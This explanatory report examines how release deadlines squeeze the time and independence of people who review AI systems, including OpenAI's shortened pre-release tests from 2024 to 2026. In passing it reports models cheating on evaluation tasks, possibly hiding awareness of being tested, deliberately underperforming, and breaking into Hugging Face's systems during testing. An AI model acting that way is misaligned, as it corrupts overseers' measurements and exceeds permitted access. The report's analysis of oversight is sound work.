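# Release deadlines and the independence of people who review AI systems

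## Who reviews AI systems, and what an independent review needs

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence rely on reviewers, people whose job is to check an AI system or its output and report faults, whether or not the company employs them. Some reviewers try to make a new model misbehave before customers get it. Others grade large numbers of its answers, examine the company's safety claims from outside, or read what an AI tool produces as part of their everyday work.

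Regulation relies on reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to catch anomalies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, observes that such rules assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume. Commercial schedules strain that assumption. A launch date or an output target can reduce the time a reviewer has, and it can also make reporting an unwelcome finding risky for the reviewer. These are separate problems, though they often occur together.

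### Four kinds of reviewer

In-house testers work for the developer and examine a model before release. A tester might spend several days trying to get a new model to give usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, log every prompt that works, and tell the release team how serious the problem is. These testers usually have better access to the model than anyone else, but they may have to hold up their own colleagues' launch.

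An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a company's system without working for the company. Much of the work is closer to auditing the company's argument than to trying out its chatbot. One such evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. For a review of an earlier pilot report, METR also interviewed key employees.

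Contract raters, often hired through a staffing firm, judge large volumes of model output. A rater might read two answers to the same medical question and pick the better one under a written guideline. The developer uses thousands of such choices to train or grade the model.

Some reviewers check AI output as part of another job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist looking for bleeding in head scans with a tool that highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability to each scan. The radiologist has to notice when the tool is wrong and override it. A senior colleague may audit the decisions later, but the radiologist is the check on the tool when the patient is being diagnosed.

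### What a reviewer needs

Who pays a reviewer affects their independence, but so do the conditions they work under. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations should test whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. An employee who has all five may well be more independent in practice than an outsider who has three days and can only use the system through a chat window.

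Time here means the review window, which runs from when the reviewer gets usable access to the decision that the review should inform. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, says the window must be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it is shorter, the paper advises taking the action out of the human approval queue and letting the machine act only within preset bounds. The paper defines expertise as being able to do the task unaided and staying in practice by doing it.

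Evidence is what outside evaluators most often lack. They typically get limited model access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A radiologist faces the same problem when a tool shows a confident score without the grounds for it.

A reviewer may only be able to advise against a release, a training run or a sign-off, or may have stop authority, which is the power to halt it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between being able to intervene and intervention being feasible. A reviewer may have a formal right to override a decision and still find that the organisation will not accept the consequences of the delay. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, likewise states that no oversight procedure can guarantee an institution's willingness to accept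 the consequences of an override.

Protection is safety from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, lost pay or any other harm for raising a concern. It has to cover minor harms too, because a tester who expects a worse assignment next quarter has a reason to word a finding gently.

None of these conditions can make up for the absence of another. If one is missing, the review can become nominal, meaning that the reviewer still completes and signs the forms but has no realistic chance of finding or stopping a fault. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for the wider arrangement, in which a system is ostensibly supervised but its reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. Gaube and colleagues describe the same problem from the position of the reviewer, who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

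A nominal review is hard to spot from its paperwork. If reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, the model may be very good or the checking may be a formality. A high correction rate is not conclusive either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations read individual cases alongside the statistics. The most informative test is to plant known faults in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. A cruder test is to compare the number of overrides with the tool's measured error rate. If a tool gets 4% of cases wrong and a reviewer signs off 500 cases in a month without overriding any, the reviewer has missed about 20 errors.

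The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Kasneci and Kasneci wrote a perspective piece with no new data, and *LAAF* reports that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly taken place under simulated conditions. The conditions draw on decades of research into how people supervise machines in aviation and industry, which is a good reason to take them seriously, but that research doesn't establish how many minutes a particular review needs.

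### How deadlines act on reviewers

The most obvious effect of a deadline is that reviewers have less time for each item. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly instead of engaging with it. Economists have measured a related effect among patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents when they have fewer hours per application. Automation bias, or undue trust in what a machine produces, is a further risk when people review AI output. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or adopt a wrong answer because the system gave it.

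Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts for automation bias. Each expert estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate moved to the wrong side too. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates.

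Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make them worse, with estimates further from the truth. The experts also relied on the AI significantly more under time pressure, which helps when the AI is right and does more harm when it is wrong. Some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between two readings, since the experts never did a second round without the AI. Overall, the AI improved accuracy and even reduced the harm done by the time limit.

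Other evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people earn more by finishing faster. These workers had no stake in the answer. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review properly. If that is right, automation bias depends partly on pay and targets, and a contract rater on a quota may resemble the Mechanical Turk worker more than the pathologist.

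A deadline also affects a review before it begins, because the launch date is set before there are any findings. A company picks a date, tells customers and books computing capacity, and only then do testers receive the finished model. In principle there may be a release gate, a point the system may not pass until a named person or body approves it. But a finding that could have informed the plan early in the project must be strong enough to overturn it once the date is public. Short testing windows tend to produce tentative findings, and OpenAI's testers have had some very short ones. A tester who reports a possible problem and asks for two more weeks therefore has little chance of delaying the launch.

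A fixed launch date also makes it riskier for a reviewer's career to object. When the schedule is loose, a concern is one input among many, but when the date is fixed, the person who raises it becomes the visible cause of a delay that colleagues, managers and perhaps investors all notice. Gaube and colleagues include willingness in their account of what makes a reviewer able to act, and this pressure undermines it. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of concerns that people don't report. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging a complaints procedure by the number of complaints, since people may stay silent for fear of being disadvantaged. The warning is about users who contest AI decisions, but it applies at least as well to employees.

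Outside evaluators don't work for the company, but they can lose access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and keep substantial leverage over the terms, so assessors may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. This pressure is inferred from incentives and is hard to observe directly, because few evaluators would admit to softening a report and a softened report looks much like a favourable one. The conditions evaluators work under do make it plausible. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find that the company controls the terms whether it invites the evaluator or pays for the work, and they cite reports of "razor-thin" turnaround times. A release deadline adds to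 the pressure, because a bad finding does the company the most harm in the last days before launch, when outside evaluators are often at work.

### The arithmetic of review time

The effect on time per item lends itself to a simple calculation. Naito states the condition for a substantive review as

V × L ≤ C

where, for any given period,

- V is the number of items that need review,
- L is the number of reviewer hours that one item takes at the required depth,
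- C is the number of reviewer hours available.

A team can properly check at most C ÷ L items, which is its throughput limit. If it is given more, it has to skip some or check some less thoroughly.

Five reviewers with six hours each have a total of 30 hours, which is C. If a proper check takes half an hour, they can handle 60 items. If a launch plan calls for 120, the work needs 60 hours, so they can either leave half the items unread or spend 15 minutes on each.

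How many faults get through depends on how quickly detection drops as review time is cut. In an invented example, 5% of items are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults in half an hour but only 50% in 15 minutes.

| Workload | Faulty items | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 items, half an hour each | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 120 items, 15 minutes each | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 120 items, 60 read fully and 60 unread | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

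With the hurried check, the team misses five times as many faults as before. It also catches slightly more, so a manager who looks only at the log of faults found would see an improvement. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors accumulate as volume grows. On these numbers, the hurried check is still better than leaving half the items unread. But a team that leaves 60 items unread knows which ones they are. Nominal review develops when a team signs off on all 120, as the hurried team does, with no record of which ones it skimmed.

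Deadlines affect C, the available reviewer hours, which equal the number of reviewers times the hours each works per day times the days in the review window. Halving the window therefore halves C and leaves V unchanged. Hiring more reviewers raises C, but Naito shows why this fix may not last. If review work grows by a steady percentage each year and capacity grows only by a steady amount, the work eventually exceeds the capacity. When work grows at 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years.

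Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and limits the analysis to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone may submit and nobody inside controls how many submissions arrive. An AI company mostly controls its own inflow, because it decides how many models to ship and how fast. It could restore the balance by waiting, but a fixed release date rules that out.

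The formula also leaves out a good deal. Fatigue is the easiest factor to add. A reviewer gets less done in the sixth hour of checking than in the first, so 30 hours on the rota may amount to 25 effective ones, which is why Naito defines C as effective capacity. L also varies, and a fluent answer with no clear source can take longer to check than to write. Some reviews cannot be divided into items. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities may need two uninterrupted weeks, and spending a quarter of that time would not produce a less detailed version of the same test.

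A team that cannot read all 120 items can read a random 60 and estimate the error rate from those. If six of the 120 are faulty, the sample will almost certainly include at least one, and the team can send the whole batch back. If only one item is faulty, the sample will miss it half the time, even if the fault is catastrophic. Sampling is therefore much more useful for estimating how good a system is on average than for ruling out a rare disaster.

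Automated screening is the remedy companies are most likely to choose. A program sorts the output and passes only suspicious items to people, which reduces V, sometimes greatly, but nobody sees the faults the program misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough. Its experiment covered only one task and one model, and did not test reviewers. Screening also doesn't keep reviewers alert. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument by Google DeepMind that its models could not covertly work against their operators. The review criticized the argument for relying on human oversight without saying what that oversight consisted of. It listed predictable ways such oversight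 fails, including alert fatigue, time pressure, and output that may exceed what people can realistically read.

### Protecting time and protecting voice

Reviewers need protection for both their time and their freedom to raise concerns, and discussions of "independent review" tend to blur the two. Minimum hours per item, a cap on the queue, or a review window that starts only when access works would protect their time. To raise concerns freely, they need rules against retaliation, an escalation route (a defined path for taking a concern past one's own manager to someone with power to act) and, if they are outsiders, the right to publish.

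An independent review needs both enough time and protection for reviewers who report bad news. A tester whom nobody can fire, but who gets the model two days before launch, can say freely that two days were too few, and not much else. If a tester has two months but a manager who punishes bad news, they will probably find the fault, but the company may never hear of it in plain words. Neither makes up for a lack of the other, though a reviewer who can speak safely can also complain about having too little time.

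In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month and said embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This would give evaluators more time, since they would no longer first see a model shortly before its release. Kalkar and colleagues still cite the time available for these evaluators as one reason to doubt how strong the findings will be. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

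Evaluators' freedom to publish has proved harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, but it says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

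*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before a review starts, which makes it harder for the developer to restrict access midway or block follow-up on a worrying result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models now risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses a safe harbour for researchers who work without an invitation, which would give good-faith safety testing the kind of legal protection that security researchers already have. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a proposal for one in March 2024.

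Even a reviewer with ample time and full protection for speaking up can report a serious fault and see the system ship on schedule. Preventing this requires authority to stop the release, or a release gate that someone is willing to keep closed. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that companies write down specific failure thresholds that would halt or reverse a release. If a company does this early enough, the debate over which failures are unacceptable happens before anyone has a launch date to defend.

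## OpenAI's shortened release tests, 2024 to 2026

Journalists reported three times between 2024 and 2026 that people who test AI models before release were getting too little time. The first two reports were about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the third was about American AI developers in general. Most of the complaints came from unnamed staff and testers, but evaluators and companies have published dates for some of the tests, so readers can partly check the reports.

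### A week for GPT-4o

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, its preparedness team had to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed these tests into about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Leadership had already set the launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up.

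OpenAI also told its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, that it would have only a limited time to analyse the test results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). This limit may have mattered more than the speed of the tests. If a model does unexpectedly well on questions about viruses, someone has to find out whether it can guide real laboratory work or has only memorised a textbook, and that usually takes another round of testing.

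OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the preparedness team said the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed timeline, and that the company was rethinking its approach. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI apparently ran every test on its list but left its advisers little time to think about the results. Nobody outside the company can tell whether two more weeks would have changed their advice.

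The one-week figure covers only part of the testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes GPT-4o's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new AI model. According to the card, outside testers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. OpenAI also held back the new voice features for further safety work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of evaluations, and its GPT-4o entry is from August 7, twelve weeks after the launch.

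### From six months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises the report. One person told the newspaper that GPT-4's testers had found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. Another, familiar with OpenAI's testing of its forthcoming model o3, called the new pace reckless, blamed it on demand, and said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

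The detail about the two months is better evidence than the general unease. A problem that takes eight weeks of probing to find will probably not turn up in a one-week test, however diligent the testers are. But later models may need less testing time than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. The experts OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 to probe GPT-4 had few earlier findings to guide them. Later testers know where to look, and may be able to check in an afternoon for a danger that once took two months to discover. Long tests are most valuable for finding dangers that testers don't yet know to look for.

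The published dates only partly support the phrase "just days". METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, which is consistent with the phrase. For o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, METR reported three weeks of work, while OpenAI's system card gave the figure as 15 days. The *Financial Times*' sources may have meant other testers or OpenAI's own staff.

METR nevertheless considered its time with o3 short. It had tested the model only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Testers who run out of time have not yet found the set-up in which the model performs best, so they tend to underestimate what it can do. When a test is meant to show whether a model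 is dangerous, underestimating its abilities is worse than overestimating them.

### Review windows in 2025 and 2026

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, so testing time did not keep shrinking. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that wider access and better methods had let METR evaluate the model more meaningfully than earlier ones.

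By July 2026, some testers were again complaining about short tests, telling Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Axios did not tie the complaint to a particular company, so it is evidence about the industry and only indirectly about OpenAI.

The table below lists testing windows that evaluators or developers have stated. miclchen collected most of them. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, often from before the developer has finished training it. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. A dash means miclchen gives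 no detail of the access.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (METR) or 15 days (system card) | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
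| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | An early snapshot, seven days before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on November 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of trying to break the model | — |
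| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than the 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints, two days apart |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

miclchen compiled the list behind these figures with an AI model and checked only some entries by hand, though METR's own pages confirm when it received GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The list also leaves out every test whose length nobody published. A company that allowed only two days for testing has little reason to publicize that, so typical windows may be shorter than the table suggests.

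Even so, most of the testing windows are eight days or less, and Anthropic gave the shortest. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a very rapid turnaround. This is evidence against explaining short windows by OpenAI's culture alone, since a competitor with a reputation for caution has done much the same. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, and only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long.

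An evaluator with too little time can decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Apollo had declined, and released the model. Apollo avoided giving a review in name only, but the public had no assessment from one of the few organisations able to provide one.

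More recently, OpenAI has given testers extensive access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, announced in June 2026, it gave METR access to the final checkpoint, to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Such access makes each day of testing more useful. A tester who can read the model's reasoning may see in an hour that it is deliberately underperforming, while inferring this from its answers could take days.

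### Rate limits and shared access

A week of access can allow much less than a week of testing. Axios reported that researchers often share one endpoint (the connection through which their software sends requests to the model) with other testers. The company caps how much work the endpoint will do in a given time, so testers soon hit the cap and cannot finish a large evaluation before the release.

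In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of 200 tasks ten times and uses half a million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per attempt, for a total of a billion tokens. If the endpoint allows ten million tokens an hour, the test takes 100 hours, or just over four days. If four teams share the endpoint equally, the test takes nearly 17 days. After a week, the team running it will have finished 42% of it, or about four attempts per task.

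The team can still report a score for every task, so the shortened test may look complete, but it is less likely to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, the full test of 2,000 attempts has an 86% chance of catching it, and the shortened test has a 57% chance.

Evaluators also lose time when they receive a new checkpoint partway through the testing window. SecureBio had to assess two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days, and Apollo got its second version of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. The evaluator must either repeat its work on the new version or assume that the earlier results still hold. METR's results for GPT-4.5 came from an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released.

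Preparation can take longer than the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To do it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where foreign governments also bid. No evaluator can do that in the week before a launch. Longer notice would help even if the developer gave evaluators no extra time with the model.

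### Why evaluators need the company's goodwill

Companies grant access to unreleased models voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan regards short windows, limited access and expensive tests as consequences of that dependence. An evaluator can refuse such conditions, but one that insists on four weeks may get no access, and the company can then launch with a different evaluator's report or with none.

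Payment is a smaller part of the problem than one might expect. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept free use of the models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. Under either policy, OpenAI still decides who sees its next model and when.

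OpenAI also decides what evaluators may publish about a model it has not released. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement count as confidential. An evaluator that finds something alarming before a launch would generally need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public. One excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on the version that OpenAI has made generally available, so the restriction is tightest while a warning could still affect the release.

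There is little sign that OpenAI has used this power to hide bad results. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to rely on the word of the two parties to the agreement.

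### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to stop tying reviews to a model's release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has argued that harm can now begin before public release, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running safety tests on them. Even a perfect review in the last week before release would have come too late to prevent that. METR had written in its report on GPT-5 that developers should ideally carry out such evaluations before or during training.

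Evaluators would receive checkpoints of the model at intervals during training. They could build their tests on the early versions, repeat them as the model improved, and watch for sudden changes. They would then need only to confirm or revise their earlier findings on the final version. They could also report a worrying result to the developer before it had announced a launch date.

Earlier testing has drawbacks. Further training can change a model's behaviour, so early results do not settle whether the finished model is safe, and evaluators still need some time with it. A developer also has to trust outsiders with its most closely guarded work, possibly for months. Longer access would still be voluntary, as a week's access is now. Chan told Axios that earlier testing helps but does not solve the basic problem of containing a model much cleverer than its developers.

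METR has since shifted its proposals towards what happens inside companies. It wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up the developer's research. This work isn't tied to a model's release date. The new focus may partly explain why METR's public list of model evaluations includes GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

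### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). That is an average of one launch every three and a half months. He had also led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

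Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks the work needs. Staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay. This problem is different from a short review window, because a team that goes straight from one system card to the next may have enough time to run its existing tests but has no quiet period to improve them.

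Robinson also objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

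Robinson's testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints of 2024 and 2025 because he put his name to it and his job let him see one launch after another. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, which makes personal resentment a less likely motive. But the passages that the press quoted are about pace and culture in general, and do not identify a test that OpenAI cut short or a misleading system card. He left around the time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the two.

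### OpenAI's defence

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Robinson by saying that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI was also tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Together with OpenAI's earlier statements, this makes a serious case that shorter tests need not be worse.

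**Automated tests.** In April 2025, the same week it released o3, OpenAI argued that its tests had to keep up with more frequent model improvements. It said advances in reasoning had made these possible, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing suite of automated evaluations, along with "deep dives" in which experts check that the automated tests measure the right things. Johannes Heidecke, the company's preparedness chief, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

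Part of this argument is right. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a week of automated testing may cover more cases than a month of manual work. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, OpenAI piloted a check that estimated how often the model would behave unsafely, using anonymised conversations broadly representative of what people had asked an earlier model. Human testers could not read enough conversations to do the same check by hand.

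But an automated test checks for the problems its designers thought of. Replaying ordinary conversations is a good way to estimate common faults, but it is poor at revealing what a determined attacker might discover. Deep dives are meant to reveal that, but the full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes them as "periodic", and OpenAI did not promise one for every release.

Recent models also make automated scores harder to trust. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete. eWeek reported in July 2026 that the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Automation can produce both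 numbers quickly, but someone still has to examine the attempts and decide which number is meaningful.

A longer window would not fix this by itself, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for as long as the test lasts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often and mention them less. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment tests can show less when a model is aware of being evaluated, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

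GPT-4's testers needed two months to find certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could test its claim about automation by running the automated suite on the same early version of GPT-4 and counting how many of those capabilities it detects. Outsiders cannot do this because they lack the old checkpoint and the unpublished tests. Without this comparison, readers of a system card cannot tell from the scores how much the suite misses.

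**Holding models back.** The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could, for instance, help a novice create a known biological threat. For a model with "Critical" capability, the safeguards must be in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which company leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI reported that the group found that o3, the first launch under the 2025 framework, did not reach the High level in any category.

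In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results, because a company that treated its tests as a formality would have gone ahead with the launch. However, the decision came during intense public scrutiny, and it does not show how the company would treat an ambiguous result under less scrutiny. It is also weak evidence about whether short testing periods miss faults, because testers evidently had enough time to find this one.

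OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although its hacking ability met the company's own Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). For models at that level, the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards. OpenAI presumably judged that its safeguards were good enough, but that judgement depended on internal evidence, which makes this case harder for outsiders to assess.

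The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the overall danger of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them while also wanting to launch.

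OpenAI now often gives a new model to a small group before releasing it to everyone else. OpenAI says it began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and promised to continue testing during the preview. For GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let the model use tools. A staged release can reveal faults that laboratory tests would have missed, and it limits how many people can exploit them in the meantime.

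How much is learned from a staged release depends on how long the stages last and what the company does with the results. A few selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The rollout of GPT-5.6 took several weeks, but OpenAI did not choose that pace entirely by itself. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.6* that at first only users approved by the White House could get access. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the alerts. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson described a training run that staff stopped by hand two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alert.

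Staged release is weakest against the dangers that the Preparedness Framework was written for. Under the framework, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or could not stop it from unfolding. OpenAI can correct a chatbot that gives rude answers the following week, but correcting a model after it has helped someone release a pathogen would not undo the harm. Tests for these risks therefore have to find the problem before release.

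## Raters and code reviewers who check AI output at speed

Pre-release testers examine one model for days or weeks, but many other reviewers check AI output item by item all day, at a pace that depends on a time limit per item or a monthly target. Journalists, unions and researchers have described two such workplaces in detail. In one, contract raters who grade Google's AI answers say the pace makes their judgements worse. In the other, a software company used AI to double its code output and its staff checked much less of the code, yet the share of changes it later undid did not rise.

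### The raters' task and the timer

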